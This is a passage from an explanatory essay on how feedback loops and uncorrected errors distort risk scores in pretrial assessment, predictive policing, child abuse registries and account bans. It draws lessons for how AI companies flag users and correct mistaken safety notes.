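An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested a classifier against bans that resulted from the classifier's own flags. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 accounts and reviewers, who see only the flagged messages, ban 900 of them. The company could report that 90 percent of the flags were correct. If 600 of the banned users were novelists, security testers or other harmless people, the true figure would be 30 percent. The measured false negative rate would be zero, however many dangerous users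 the classifier had missed, because only flagged users are banned.

The company would need evidence that did not depend on the flags. Criminologists use surveys of victims and confidential interviews about people's own offences, which can reveal crimes that never led to an arrest. An AI company could trace confirmed cyberattacks back to the accounts used to prepare them, including accounts it had never flagged. It could also choose banned users at random and invite them to document what they were working on, instead of hearing only from those who appeal. If users agreed, researchers could compare the notes about them with hospital records of suicide and self-harm, much as researchers did with risk scores in Colorado.

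All of these sources have gaps. Investigators rarely learn which assistant an attacker used, people may lie about their intentions, and those who agree to share medical records may differ from those who refuse. But their errors would at least have different causes from the classifier's. Evidence from several sources indicating that most flagged users were dangerous would be much stronger than a high ban rate.

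## How unproved charges and detention raise later pretrial scores

A person's risk score can rise without any change in their conduct if the next score counts the results of earlier decisions about them. This can happen with the Public Safety Assessment, the score that courts tested in Dane County and Utah. An unproved charge can lead to a stricter recommendation, and jail before trial makes a guilty plea more likely. The conviction then adds points to the person's score after the next arrest. Researchers have measured these steps separately but have not followed the same defendants through all of them. The effect of jail on guilty pleas is well supported, but the score's own contribution seems small.

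### What the Public Safety Assessment counts

The tool adds up points from nine facts about a defendant to predict missed hearings, new arrests and new arrests for violence. The table lists the points from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool.

| Fact about the defendant | Missing court | New arrest | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
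| Aged 22 or younger | | 2 | |
| Current charge is violent | | | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any past conviction | 1 | | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | | 1 | |
| Past felony conviction | | 1 | |
| Past violent convictions (1 or 2; 3 or more) | | 1; 2 | 1; 2 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years (1; 2 or more) | 2; 4 | 1; 2 | |
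| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | | |
| Past sentence of 14 days or more in jail or prison | | 2 | |

Staff convert each of the first two totals to a score from 1 to 6. Four points in the last column produce a violence flag.

Some of these facts count for less over time. A defendant loses 2 points on turning 23, and a missed hearing adds fewer points after two years. The tool also leaves out juvenile records and past arrests that did not end in conviction, which makes it less strict than Allegheny's "has ever been in jail" measure. But a pending charge counts even though no court has ruled on it, and it adds 3 points to the new-arrest total, more than any other fact.

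Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) requires staff to count a missed hearing even if the court later dismissed the case, no record confirms that the defendant received the summons, or the defendant says they were in hospital that day. Staff can tell the judge about the defendant's explanation. These rules keep scoring consistent but leave the judge to correct errors in the score.

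### From one arrest to the next

Suppose police arrest a 30-year-old man for shoplifting. He has no criminal record and gets the lowest possible risk score, 1, for both missing court and being arrested again. The judge sets bail at $500, which he cannot pay. After he has spent 20 days in jail, the prosecutor offers him a sentence of time served if he pleads guilty. He accepts and goes home.

Police later arrest him again on another nonviolent charge. His new scores depend on how the first case went.

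| What happened in the first case | Missing court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors dropped the charge | 1 | 1 |
| The case is still open | 2 | 3 |
| He pleaded guilty and got no jail sentence | 2 | 2 |
| He pleaded guilty and got 20 days, already served | 2 | 3 |
| Prosecutors dropped the charge, but he missed a hearing within the past two years | 3 | 2 |
| Prosecutors dropped the charge, but he missed a hearing more than two years ago | 2 | 1 |

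The plea deal raises his new-arrest score from 1 to 3, whether or not he stole anything. Under the manual, a sentence of "time served" counts as a jail sentence if it was at least 14 days. The manual sets no time limit on convictions or jail sentences, so he would still have these points at age 60 unless a court cleared the conviction.

However, the tool's rules limit this effect. The tool considers only whether someone has a misdemeanour conviction, not how many, so a second plea of the same kind would not raise the score. Under the rules San Francisco used in 2016 and 2017, scores of 2 and 3 both led to the most lenient recommendation, so the plea alone would not have changed the advice to the judge, although it would have brought him closer to a stricter recommendation.

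### Charges that did not end in conviction

The current charges can affect a recommendation much more than an old plea. Lum, Boudin and Price (2020), in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*, studied how often this happened in San Francisco. "Overbooking" means booking someone into jail on more serious charges than the facts may justify. Police officers choose the booking charges with almost no oversight. For example, an officer who finds one illegal gun could book the person on charges for three.

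Prosecutors review the charges within about 48 hours, but San Francisco calculated the score within 24 hours so that low-risk people could leave jail quickly. The recommendation therefore relied on the police's version of the case.

In San Francisco, booking charges could override the recommendation based on a person's 1-to-6 scores, although they did not change the scores themselves. A robbery charge led directly to "Release Not Recommended", the strictest of four levels. Some other charges, including arson and misdemeanour domestic violence, made the recommendation one level stricter. A violent charge also added points towards the violence flag, which could make the recommendation stricter.

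Suppose a woman with a clean record gets into a scuffle in a shop. Police book her for robbery, but she is later convicted only of theft. The robbery charge would move her from the most lenient recommendation to the strictest, even though her scores would stay at 1.

Lum and colleagues collected 1,916 assessments of the public defender's clients from the tool's pilot in 2016 and 2017. For the 88 percent whose charges had all been settled, they recalculated the recommendation using only the charges that ended in conviction.

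| Share of cases | Using booking charges | Using only convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Charge led directly to the strictest recommendation | 29.4 percent | 8.7 percent |
| Charge or violence flag raised the recommendation one level | 23.7 percent | 9.1 percent |
| Violence flag | 20.2 percent | 9.3 percent |

In 27.4 percent of cases, charges that did not end in conviction made the recommendation stricter. Such charges put 24.5 percent of Black defendants and 18.1 percent of others directly into the strictest category. But the share whose final recommendation became stricter was almost the same in both groups, at about 27 percent. More Black defendants already had one of the two strictest basic recommendations before staff considered the charges, so there was less room for theirs to become stricter. A city that made its basic recommendations more lenient could therefore create a racial gap in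 the effect of such charges unless it also changed the rules on charges.

Some of the cases in the 27 percent figure may have involved true charges, since prosecutors may drop a true charge because a witness disappears or as part of a plea deal. The figure could also be too low. If a stricter recommendation keeps someone in jail and they plead guilty to get out, the inflated charge becomes a conviction and looks justified in the data.

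Lum and colleagues also object that the added restrictions reflect policy, not measured risk. A judge who reads "Release Not Recommended" may think that data on past defendants show this person is dangerous, when the recommendation may come entirely from a list of charges. Newer versions of the tool treat such rules as additional guidance. Under the 2022 manual, staff should redo the relevant part of the score if a charge changes from violent to nonviolent, but by then the person may already have spent days in jail.

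### How jail leads to guilty pleas

People jailed before trial are more likely to be convicted. Detention itself may raise the chance of conviction, or judges may jail the people with the strongest evidence against them. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) separated these explanations in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* by using differences in how often bail judges detained defendants.

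Dobbie and colleagues analysed 421,065 cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. Judges rotated through shifts, so chance largely determined which defendants got a strict one. Suppose one judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants and another releases 50 of a similar 100. If the more lenient judge's group has 1.4 fewer convictions, dividing 1.4 by the 10 extra releases implies that release lowers each of those defendants' chance of conviction by 14 percentage points on average. The researchers used a more elaborate version of this calculation and counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days of the bail hearing.

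| Outcome | Average among jailed defendants | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|
| Found guilty of any offence | 57.8 percent | −14.0 points |
| Pleaded guilty | 44.1 percent | −10.8 points |
| Missed a hearing (Philadelphia only) | 12.1 percent | +15.6 points |
| New arrest before the case ended | 15.5 percent | +18.9 points |
| New arrest after the case ended | 34.3 percent | −12.1 points |
| Any new arrest within two years | 46.2 percent | +1.5 points, not statistically significant |

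These effects apply to defendants whose release depended on which judge they got, about 13 percent of the total. They do not show what would happen if courts released the people whom every judge would jail.

The extra guilty pleas most likely occur because jail weakens a defendant's bargaining position. It is easier to wait at home for the prosecutor to drop a weak case than in jail, where a defendant may lose a job or a flat in the meantime. Released defendants were also less likely to plead guilty in return for time served.

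Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, found a similar effect in less serious cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. They compared jailed and released defendants with the same bail amount and similar charges, criminal histories and personal characteristics. They also used the timing of arrests as a check, because people can get bail money more easily at some times than at others. Both methods gave similar results.

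In a 2016 draft of the study, Heaton and colleagues estimate that jail before trial raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, a 25 percent increase, and the chance of a jail sentence by 17 points. More than half of the county's misdemeanour defendants were jailed before trial, so even a moderate effect on each person could add many convictions.

The two studies agree, which is strong evidence that pretrial detention itself causes convictions. They don't show how many of the extra guilty pleas came from innocent people. Guilty people who would have escaped conviction for lack of evidence may also plead guilty to get out of jail. In either case, the conviction that resulted from detention raises the person's next score.

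### Does jail before trial increase later crime?

If jail makes people more likely to commit crimes, a higher score afterwards may partly reflect a real increase in danger. The studies all find that jail prevents some crime in the short term, because people in jail have less opportunity to commit it, and that it seems to increase crime later. Their findings on the net effect differ.

In Philadelphia and Miami, the two effects nearly cancelled out over two years. But the estimate is imprecise, and release could have done anything from lowering the chance of a new arrest by about 11 percentage points to raising it by about 14. In Harris County, people who had been jailed accumulated 30 percent more felony charges and 20 percent more misdemeanour charges than similar released defendants in the 18 months after the bail hearing.

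The difference could arise because the Harris County study covered only misdemeanours, for which time in jail is usually short and so prevents less crime. Its main comparison is also reliable only if it accounted for every important difference between jailed and released people, whereas comparisons based on the rotation of judges are better protected against hidden differences. The evidence therefore does not show that jail before trial generally increases crime, but there is also little sign that it reduces crime over two years for defendants in close cases.

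### How strong the loop is

Release can also raise a later score, because people at home can miss hearings. In the Philadelphia and Miami results, release made a missed hearing 15.6 percentage points more likely. A recent missed hearing adds 2 points to the missing-court total, so the average increase is about 0.31 points. Release also made a conviction 14 percentage points less likely, which lowers the total by an average of up to 0.14 points. On this rough comparison, a released defendant could have a higher missing-court score for the first two years than a similar defendant who stayed in jail.

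After two years, the two effects on that score almost cancel. The old missed hearing no longer counts in the new-arrest score, but the conviction and any jail sentence of at least 14 days still do, so jail before trial has the more lasting effect. Jail before trial also compares worse for people with no recent offences, because it increased their chance of conviction more and prevented fewer missed hearings.

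The score itself probably adds little to this process. In Dane County, decisions matched the recommendation only about 5 percentage points more often when the commissioner could see it. Suppose a mistakenly strict recommendation leads judges to jail 5 more of every 100 defendants. If jail raises the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, jailing those 5 people would lead to an average of 0.7 extra convictions, compared with 14 if all 100 were jailed. The 0.7 estimate combines results from different places, but it suggests that most of the loop would remain if a court abandoned the score.

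Courts can also reduce the harm by jailing fewer people. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without bail. It cut the total hours people spent in jail by 43 percent. Missed hearings rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7. Missed hearings would still add points to a later Public Safety Assessment, so courts would need to help people attend.

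### Harcourt's ratchet effect

A loop can also distort how police see a whole group. The law professor Bernard Harcourt called one version of this the ratchet effect in his 2007 book *Against Prediction*. In a passage quoted by Diggit Magazine, he defines it as a "disproportionality that grows over time", meaning that a group's share of the people police catch moves further from its share of the people who offend.

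*Harcourt contra divinationem*, Shalizi's review of the book, describes the basic model. In this model, a population contains a majority and a minority that police can tell apart, and members of the minority are more likely to offend. The question is whether police should use that fact to decide whom to search.

Suppose the minority makes up 20 percent of the population and 30 percent of offenders. If police search everyone at the same rate, 30 percent of the people they arrest will come from the minority. Now suppose they divide next year's searches in proportion to this year's arrests. The minority gets 30 percent of the searches and, because each search of its members is more likely to find an offender, 42 percent of the arrests. If police repeat the process, the minority's share of arrests rises to 56 percent and then 68 percent, while its share of offenders remains 30 percent.

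*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018) objects that Harcourt's argument assumes searches deter nobody. If members of the minority offended less because police searched them more, a smaller share of searches would find offenders, and police would have less reason to keep increasing searches. The example also assumes that police treat arrest totals as a measure of crime. They could avoid that mistake by recording how many people they search in each group and comparing arrests per search.

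Deterrence is less helpful when the flags in the loop are false. A novelist wrongly flagged for asking about poisons was not planning a crime, so deterrence can only discourage them from asking for help with the novel.

### Police find crime where they look

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar loop between neighbourhoods. Predictive policing software directs officers to places based on crime records. If officers mostly record crimes in the places they visit, the software's later data depend on where it sent them.

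The model is an urn in which red balls represent past crime records from area A and black balls represent those from area B. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The only officer goes to A if the ball is red and to B if it is black. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn, which makes a future visit to that area more likely.

When both areas have the same crime rate, the urn is not a reliable way to find that out. If it starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 100 percent. That share is determined by chance in the early draws, and later records seem to confirm it.

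When the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other. The reason is that the urn counts the number of patrols twice. If n is the number of balls for an area and λ is the chance of finding a crime on a visit, the expected share of new balls for A is:

(n_A × λ_A) / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

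The correct share is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B), which leaves out n, the effect of past records on where the officer goes.

But this result describes the very long run. If each area starts with 100 records, then on the model's average path the area with the 11 percent rate would receive 90 percent of patrols only after about 3 trillion recorded crimes, more than any police force would ever record. When crime rates differ only slightly, early luck is the more realistic problem.

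The distortion can happen much faster if the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. One area had 56.7 percent of the drug crime, and each record had a 1 percent chance of disappearing per day. Over 1,000 simulated days, that area came to receive essentially all the patrols. Expiry can speed up the distortion in this model because new records then make up a larger share of the total. It limits how long a mistake lasts but doesn't correct bias in how new evidence is collected.

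Residents' reports help a great deal because they can come from places police did not visit. If the software weights these reports and crimes discovered by police equally, the study's formula sends about 60 percent of patrols to the first Oakland area, close to the correct 57 percent. This assumes that residents report crime accurately and that more patrols don't lead to more reports.

The researchers also propose a correction. Suppose police spend 90 percent of their time in A and find 90 crimes, and spend 10 percent in B and find 10. The software should ignore 90 percent of the discoveries in A and 10 percent of those in B. That leaves 9 from each area, which correctly suggests that their crime rates are equal. When the researchers filtered the data this way in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the predictions moved around the correct shares instead of fluctuating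 wildly.

This evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, so it does not show how often real police forces create such loops. The correction also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a crime wherever they are. If they ignored drug use in B and recorded every case in A, adjusting for patrol time would not be enough.

### A feedback loop in a user's score

The same mathematics applies to an AI assistant that checks suspicious users more often. Suppose a company gives each user a score, every flag adds one point, and old points gradually fade. For a harmless user, the average score follows this rule:

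next score = d × score + f × (c + k × score)

Here d is the share of the score that persists from one week to the next, and f is the chance that a check produces a false flag. The user gets c routine checks per week and k extra checks for each point of the score.

Suppose d = 0.8, f = 0.02 and c = 10. Without extra checks, routine ones add an average of 0.2 points per week, and the score settles at 1, where it loses 0.2 points per week. With extra checks, it settles at:

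(f × c) / (1 − d − f × k)

This works only while d + f × k is less than 1. Above 1, the extra checks add points faster than old points fade. At exactly 1, the extra flags replace every point that fades, and the routine checks keep adding more.

| Extra checks per point (k) | Average score after 10 weeks, starting from 0 | After 50 weeks | Long run | How much of a 5-point mistake remains after 10 weeks |
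|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10.0 | Rises without limit | 5 points |

The last column shows how a loop can make an early error permanent. The company's rule still removes 20 percent of the score every week, but when k is 10, the error causes enough extra checks, and so enough new false flags, to replace what the rule removes.

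The loop also magnifies differences between harmless users. When k is 5, the score of someone with a false-flag rate of 2 percent settles at 2. At 3 percent, it settles at 6, and at 4 percent it rises without limit. A nurse or a security tester could therefore end up with an extremely high score under a rule that works well for most people. The model of expiring restrictions on ChatGPT accounts had the same weakness.

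A real score could not rise forever, because a user sends a limited number of messages. If the company could check at most 100 of them per week, the score with k = 10 would settle at about 10, which is still ten times as high as with no extra checks. If the company also made the checks stricter as the score rose, f would increase and the score would settle higher.

The company could remove this loop with a correction like the one for police patrols, giving each flag less weight the more extra checks a user got. If a user got 10 routine checks and 10 extra ones, each flag would count for half a point. The harmless user's average score would then settle at 1 for any value of k. A dangerous user who triggered a flag in half of all checks would settle at 25, so the system could still tell them apart. The correction would not help a nurse whose ordinary questions kept triggering flags, because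 it would not fix the classifier's errors.

No AI laboratory has announced using this exact rule. OpenAI's account-level checks come closest, but no laboratory has published values for d, f, c or k in ordinary use. SecureBio's test results for Astra are only a rough guide to f.

A company could work out d and k from its rules and count c in its logs. It could also put an upper limit on the average f without reading anyone's conversations. If only 1 user in 10,000 is dangerous and users get similar numbers of checks, almost all checks involve harmless people, so the average false-flag rate cannot be much higher than the share of all checks that produce a flag. Publishing how flags are spread across accounts would be even more useful, because a low average could hide a small group of harmless users who are flagged every week.

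## Removing a wrong record: child abuse registries, criminal records and account bans

A mistaken finding can keep raising a person's later scores until someone removes it. In places that publish figures, few people challenge a record, but those who do usually win. Some who win are cleared by one office while another keeps the record unchanged.

### The Humphries case

The best-known example is *Humphries v. County of Los Angeles* (Bybee, 2009), an opinion from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. In March 2001, Craig Humphries's 15-year-old daughter drove the family car from California to her mother's house in Utah. She reported that Craig and his wife, Wendy, had abused her for months, and an emergency doctor recorded bruises that did not look accidental. Los Angeles sheriff's detectives arrested the couple in April. The county put their two other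 children in foster care, although both said they weren't afraid and wanted to go home.

In June, a juvenile court found the allegations "not true" and ordered that the couple keep custody of the children. The prosecutor then learned that a surgeon had removed a skin cancer from the daughter's shoulder in November 2000. He had examined her whole body at that visit and two others during the months when the abuse supposedly happened, and had seen no sign of it. The criminal court dismissed the case, declared the couple "factually innocent" of the torture charge on which police had booked them, and ordered their arrest records sealed and destroyed.

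None of this affected the Child Abuse Central Index, a state database of suspected abusers. The day after the arrests, a detective had reported the case to the state as "substantiated", which at the time required only "credible evidence". The state deleted "inconclusive" reports after ten years if no new report arrived, but kept substantiated ones indefinitely.

The letter notifying the couple of the listing told them to write to the same detective if they disagreed. When their lawyer contacted the sheriff's department in 2002, the detective had left the unit. A sergeant reviewed the case and refused to change it, reasoning that the filing of charges suggested "some sort of crime did occur". In October 2003, the state asked the department whether the report was still substantiated, and a clerical worker confirmed that it was.

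California required many agencies to check the index before they licensed someone to care for children or placed a child with a relative. The couple wanted to volunteer at a community centre that also checked the index. Wendy, a special education teacher, feared that the listing would affect the renewal of her teaching credentials.

### What the court required

The US Constitution forbids states to deprive people of liberty without a fair procedure. Damage to someone's reputation alone does not trigger this protection. The Ninth Circuit held that the listing qualified because it carried a burden as well as a damaging label. Agencies had to consult the index and investigate before they could approve a listed person. The court then weighed the couple's interest, the state's interest and the risk of error.

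California argued that the couple already had ways to correct a mistake. They could try to persuade the detective, but he would be reviewing his own decision, with no standard to follow and nobody to overrule him. They could apply for a licence and hope the agency reached its own conclusion, but the agency could not change the index even if it believed them. If it refused the licence, they could sometimes go to court, but winning would not remove the listing either.

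The court also rejected the idea that removing false entries would endanger children. Each false entry makes the index less useful for identifying abusers, and an index that listed every Californian would be no use at all. In a pilot review in San Diego County, the state had found that about half of one agency's listings should be removed because the agency no longer had the supporting documents. A report is very hard to check without those documents, though their absence doesn't prove it was false.

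The court did not order a particular system, but at a minimum California had to notify people promptly and offer them some kind of hearing before someone other than the original investigator, with a clear standard for keeping a name on the index. The hearing could take place after the person was listed, and police could still keep private files on unproved suspicions. The index needed stronger safeguards because other agencies had to act on it. An AI company could similarly distinguish between a log that only its investigators read and a note that changes the answers a user gets.

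In 2010, the Supreme Court took up the narrower question of whether Los Angeles County was liable for the violation. According to SCOTUSblog's *Los Angeles County v. Humphries*, it ruled 8 to 0 that people who sue a local government under federal civil rights law must show that its own policy or custom caused the injury, even if they want only a court order rather than money. The justices did not overturn the finding that the procedure was unfair. But as Prison Legal News' *Municipality May Be Held Liable Under §1983 Only for Its Own Violations* explains, the county could now argue in the lower court that the state's policy was to blame. Los Angeles Times' *High court shields county in child abuse listing case* (2010) reported that the couple had been fighting for nine years by then.

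In January 2012, California removed inconclusive reports from the index, and police and sheriff's departments stopped submitting new reports. People listed by a county welfare agency gained a right to a hearing, unless a court had already found that the abuse occurred. If they win, the agency must notify the state, which must remove the listing. Under these rules, a sheriff's detective could not have put the Humphries on the index.

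### New York's register and the 75 percent figure

California had no appeals, and so no reversal rate to examine, but New York's reversal rate became important evidence in *Valmonte v. Bane*, a 1994 case about the state's register of child abuse and maltreatment. The opinion, which the legal site Syfert reproduces, describes a mother who slapped her 11-year-old daughter for stealing. Someone at the girl's school called the state hotline, and the county concluded that the mother had used excessive corporal punishment. A family court dismissed the case on condition that the family attend counselling, but the mother's name stayed on the register.

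Child care employers had to check the register, and could hire a listed person only if they wrote down why that person was suitable. The county needed only "some credible evidence" to list someone, and the first appeal used the same test. A stricter test, whether the allegation was more likely true than not, applied only after someone had lost a job or licence because of the listing.

Under one rule, a parent automatically lost the register appeal if a family court found that they had abused a child, but did not automatically win it if the court dismissed the case.

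The appeals court found that nearly 75 percent of people who asked the state to remove their names eventually succeeded. In a 2019 opinion excerpted by Alexi, a legal research company, the same court recalled that the high risk of error had been "the deciding factor". The mother's interest in working and the state's interest in protecting children were both very strong, so neither settled the case.

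A high reversal rate is good evidence that the original standard lets in weak cases. Suppose there are 100 cases, and in each the evidence makes maltreatment 30 percent likely. A caseworker could reasonably find "some credible evidence" in all of them and list 100 parents, 70 of whom did nothing wrong. A standard of "more likely than not" would list none of them, but would miss the 30 who did mistreat a child. The lower standard may be sensible for deciding whom to visit again, but it is much harder to justify for deciding who can work in a nursery.

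The rate does not show how many people on the whole register are there by mistake. Suppose the register lists 1,000 people, 250 of them appeal and 175 win. Even if every win corrects a real error, the total also depends on how many of the 750 who never appealed were listed by mistake.

| Assumption about the 750 people who did not appeal | Share of all 1,000 listings that are wrong |
|---|---|
| All of their listings are correct | 17.5 percent |
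| Their listings are wrong as often as the others | 70 percent |
| All of their listings are wrong | 92.5 percent |

People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the 70 percent too high for the register as a whole. But innocent people may also fail to appeal because they never got the letter, could not afford a lawyer or did not expect to be believed. The state could estimate how many unchallenged listings are wrong by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of them.

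### What New York changed

After the 1994 ruling, a New York court held in *Smith v. Perales*, reproduced by Cetient, that "some credible evidence" was no longer enough to keep a name on the register after a challenge. But caseworkers kept using that standard for new listings for almost three decades. For investigations that began in 2022 or later, the state required them to find that the allegation was more likely true than not.

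New York also changed its rules so that a dismissal in family court settles the register appeal in the parent's favour. Before the reform, employers could see unproved allegations for up to 28 years, according to the New York City Bar Association's *Support for Amendments to the Administration of the Statewide Register*. They can now see most neglect findings for eight years.

Parents still win most appeals. ACLU's *Complaint Poe et al. v. Harris Madden et al* (2026), a class action filed in February, cites state data in which roughly 70 percent of people who brought a challenge succeeded. In 2021, parents won at least partly in 688 of 932 hearings. However, a win doesn't always mean the allegation was false, because the state also seals a report, hiding it from employers, if the conduct happened but has no bearing on work with children. Many of these cases also began under the old standard,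 so a separate success rate for investigations since 2022 would be a better test of the reform.

The lawsuit is mainly about delay. The state has 90 days to complete its first review of an appeal, but between 2020 and mid-2025 it took more than a year in over 8,000 of about 29,500 cases. Of the roughly 20,400 people who then had a hearing, more than 4,800 waited at least a year for a decision. The reports against one grandmother concerned the condition of her home. She had her hearing in May 2023 and still had no decision 576 days later.

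This register has a long history of delays. Belcher (2010), in *Lawsuit Challenges New York's Child Abuse Registry*, reported that up to 25,000 people had requested hearings since 2003, and that the requests sat in a backlog for years and some were shredded. The state agreed in a settlement to shorten the waits, but the complaint alleges that it has failed to meet the agreed deadlines since the settlement ended in 2014.

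A person who doesn't know about a listing cannot appeal it. One plaintiff, under the pseudonym Patrick Poe, says that he and his ex-wife briefly struggled over their son's scooter in November 2023. An anonymous caller reported a physical confrontation, and the city listed him the next month without speaking to him. He says no letter arrived and he found out in July 2025, when a new employer ran a background check. His hearing was set for April 2026. This document gives only his side of the incident, but his account is consistent with a system that sends notices by post and accepts appeals only by post.

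Most listed parents probably never appeal. The state handled about 5,400 first reviews a year, but NYCLU's *Parents Sue New York Over Unconstitutional Delays* puts the number of new listings in the tens of thousands a year. Parents have no right to a free lawyer at these hearings, even though a lawyer represents the government.

### Criminal records and the cost of having to ask

Michigan provides a better measure of how many people use a procedure that would help them. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) studied people there who had become eligible to have a conviction set aside, which hides it from the public. Only 6.5 percent had one set aside within five years. Most of these convictions were correct when recorded, so the study concerns old records more than wrong ones. But a wrongly listed parent also has to learn about a procedure and complete it.

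The few people who managed to clear their records had very low rates of later crime, which compared favourably with the general population's. Within a year, their wages were more than 22 percent above what their earlier trend predicted, mostly because people without steady work found it. Some of this gain may reflect who applies, since people about to look for a job have a good reason to clear their records first. Clearing everyone's record might therefore raise average wages by less. The low crime rates still weaken the argument that the public needed to be warned about these applicants.

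Expungement had a tiny effect on Michigan's criminal records overall. Criminal Legal News' *Groundbreaking Empirical Study Expungement Released* quotes the researchers' estimate that the state granted about 2,000 set-asides a year while its courts added about 300,000 new convictions.

Starr (2021), in *Expungement Reform in Arizona*, argues that states should clear eligible records automatically, because a "bureaucratic, costly process" is unnecessary now that software can find them. Slides by Prescott and Starr (2021) list five states that adopted automatic clearing between 2018 and 2020, including Michigan, where it began in 2023. Software that missed one eligible person in ten because of poor data would still clear 900 of every 1,000, compared with 65 under Michigan's old process.

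A computer can remove records automatically when it can check the rule, such as whether ten years have passed since the sentence, but it can't detect that a teenager lied to the police. A system therefore needs both expiry dates, which remove old records without anyone having to ask, and appeals, which can remove a false record while it is still recent. The longer ChatGPT keeps a safety summary, the more a user with a false one needs an appeal.

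A cleared record can survive in copies. Police and some other agencies in Michigan can still see convictions that a court has set aside. Since 1976, New York has required officials to seal arrests that did not lead to conviction, but Lyon reports in *New York City Cops Using Supposedly Sealed Arrest Records* that police kept using them. *Curbing Collateral Punishment* (2018) describes how prosecutors can cite arrest data when they argue about bail, and how the data can lead officials to label someone a gang member. About half of the city's misdemeanour arrests end in dismissal, but sealing an arrest doesn't necessarily remove the gang label.

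### Wrongful account bans

Technology companies can remove a wrong record in seconds, but they can also refuse to, even after outside authorities have cleared the user. In 2022 the New York Times described a San Francisco father whose toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs so that a doctor could review them before a video appointment, and the father's phone copied them to his Google account. Google's software flagged them as child abuse material, and Google closed the account and reported him. He lost his email, family photographs and the phone number he had through Google.

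The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. The father asked the investigator to tell Google, but the investigator could not help. He then appealed to Google with the police report. Google still refused to reopen the account, and also pointed to a family video in it that its reviewers had found concerning. Google may have been applying its own rules instead of the criminal law, which it has a right to do. But the father had no independent person to explain the photographs to, and as with the Humphries, an official finding of innocence did not change the record that was hurting him.

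In 2026, Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users, banned users for uploading harmless images. Its software compares uploads with known harmful images, and it flagged some by mistake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) lists grids, spreadsheets, chessboards and game images among them. Discord intended to pause a user's uploads while an employee reviewed the image, but a bug banned the whole account and kept the ban in place when the reviewer found nothing wrong.

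The bug affected more than 8,000 accounts between May and early July. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* quotes Discord's co-founder as saying the company had restored all of them, although Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) notes that a reader-written correction on X disputed this. Discord acknowledged that it should have caught the problem sooner. A simple automatic count of accounts still banned after a reviewer had cleared them could have done so, because that number should always be close to zero.

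ChatGPT's age prediction handles corrections better than either. An adult mistaken for a teenager can have the teenage restrictions lifted with proof of age, which comes from outside the system that made the mistake and overrides any later guess. But the adult has to give a face scan or an identity document to another company, and some will prefer to accept the restrictions.

### The steps of correction

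To correct a record, a person first has to receive notice that it exists. They then need access to what it contains, which data protection law guarantees in some countries. The reviewer needs a standard of proof and the power to change the record. Finally, someone has to remove the copies, along with any conclusions that others drew from it. Failure at any step can leave the person where they started, so the share of wrong records that a system fully corrects is roughly:

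share notified × share who challenge × share who win × share whose copies are removed

Suppose 1,000 people have wrong records and 80 percent of them get a notice. Of those notified, 25 percent challenge the record, 70 percent of the challengers win, and the correction reaches every copy in 75 percent of the successful cases. The system then fully corrects 105 of the 1,000 records. The table shows how three changes would affect that number.

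| Change | Wrong records fully corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| Every challenge succeeds | 150 |
| Half of the people notified bring a challenge | 210 |
| Staff review every record without waiting for a challenge, and find 60 percent of the errors | 450 |

The numbers are invented, but when so few people appeal, getting more people to appeal helps more than making appeals more accurate, and reviewing records without waiting for an appeal helps most. An AI company could have staff review every note that has changed an answer more than once. This would cover the people whom a mistake affects most, and would take much less reading than going through every user's conversations, which staff could not do and most users would not want.

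Removing the conclusions drawn from a wrong note is likely to be the hardest step for an assistant. Suppose a model mistakes a line from a novel for a real threat and writes a note that the user has threatened a neighbour. A week later, the user asks about poisons for the next chapter, and the model writes a second note that reads "continued interest in methods after earlier threat". Deleting the first note leaves the second, which now looks like independent evidence. The company could prevent this by recording which earlier notes the model read before writing each new one. When a reviewer deleted the first note, the software could find the second and delete it or have the model rewrite it from the original conversation.

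## Legal rights to see and contest a risk score

A person who cannot get a company to correct a record can sometimes turn to a regulator or a court. In the European Union, people can ask to see and correct most records about them, and a stricter rule limits automated decisions that significantly affect them. It is unclear whether a guarded answer from ChatGPT affects a person enough for that rule to apply, and no known ruling has applied it to an AI assistant's safety notes. People in the United States have no general right to contest a risk score. Several states require some chatbots to detect signs of suicide risk, which gives companies a reason to flag more people.

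### A secret score at sentencing

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision for fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car during a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for the judge included his COMPAS scores, which rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation.

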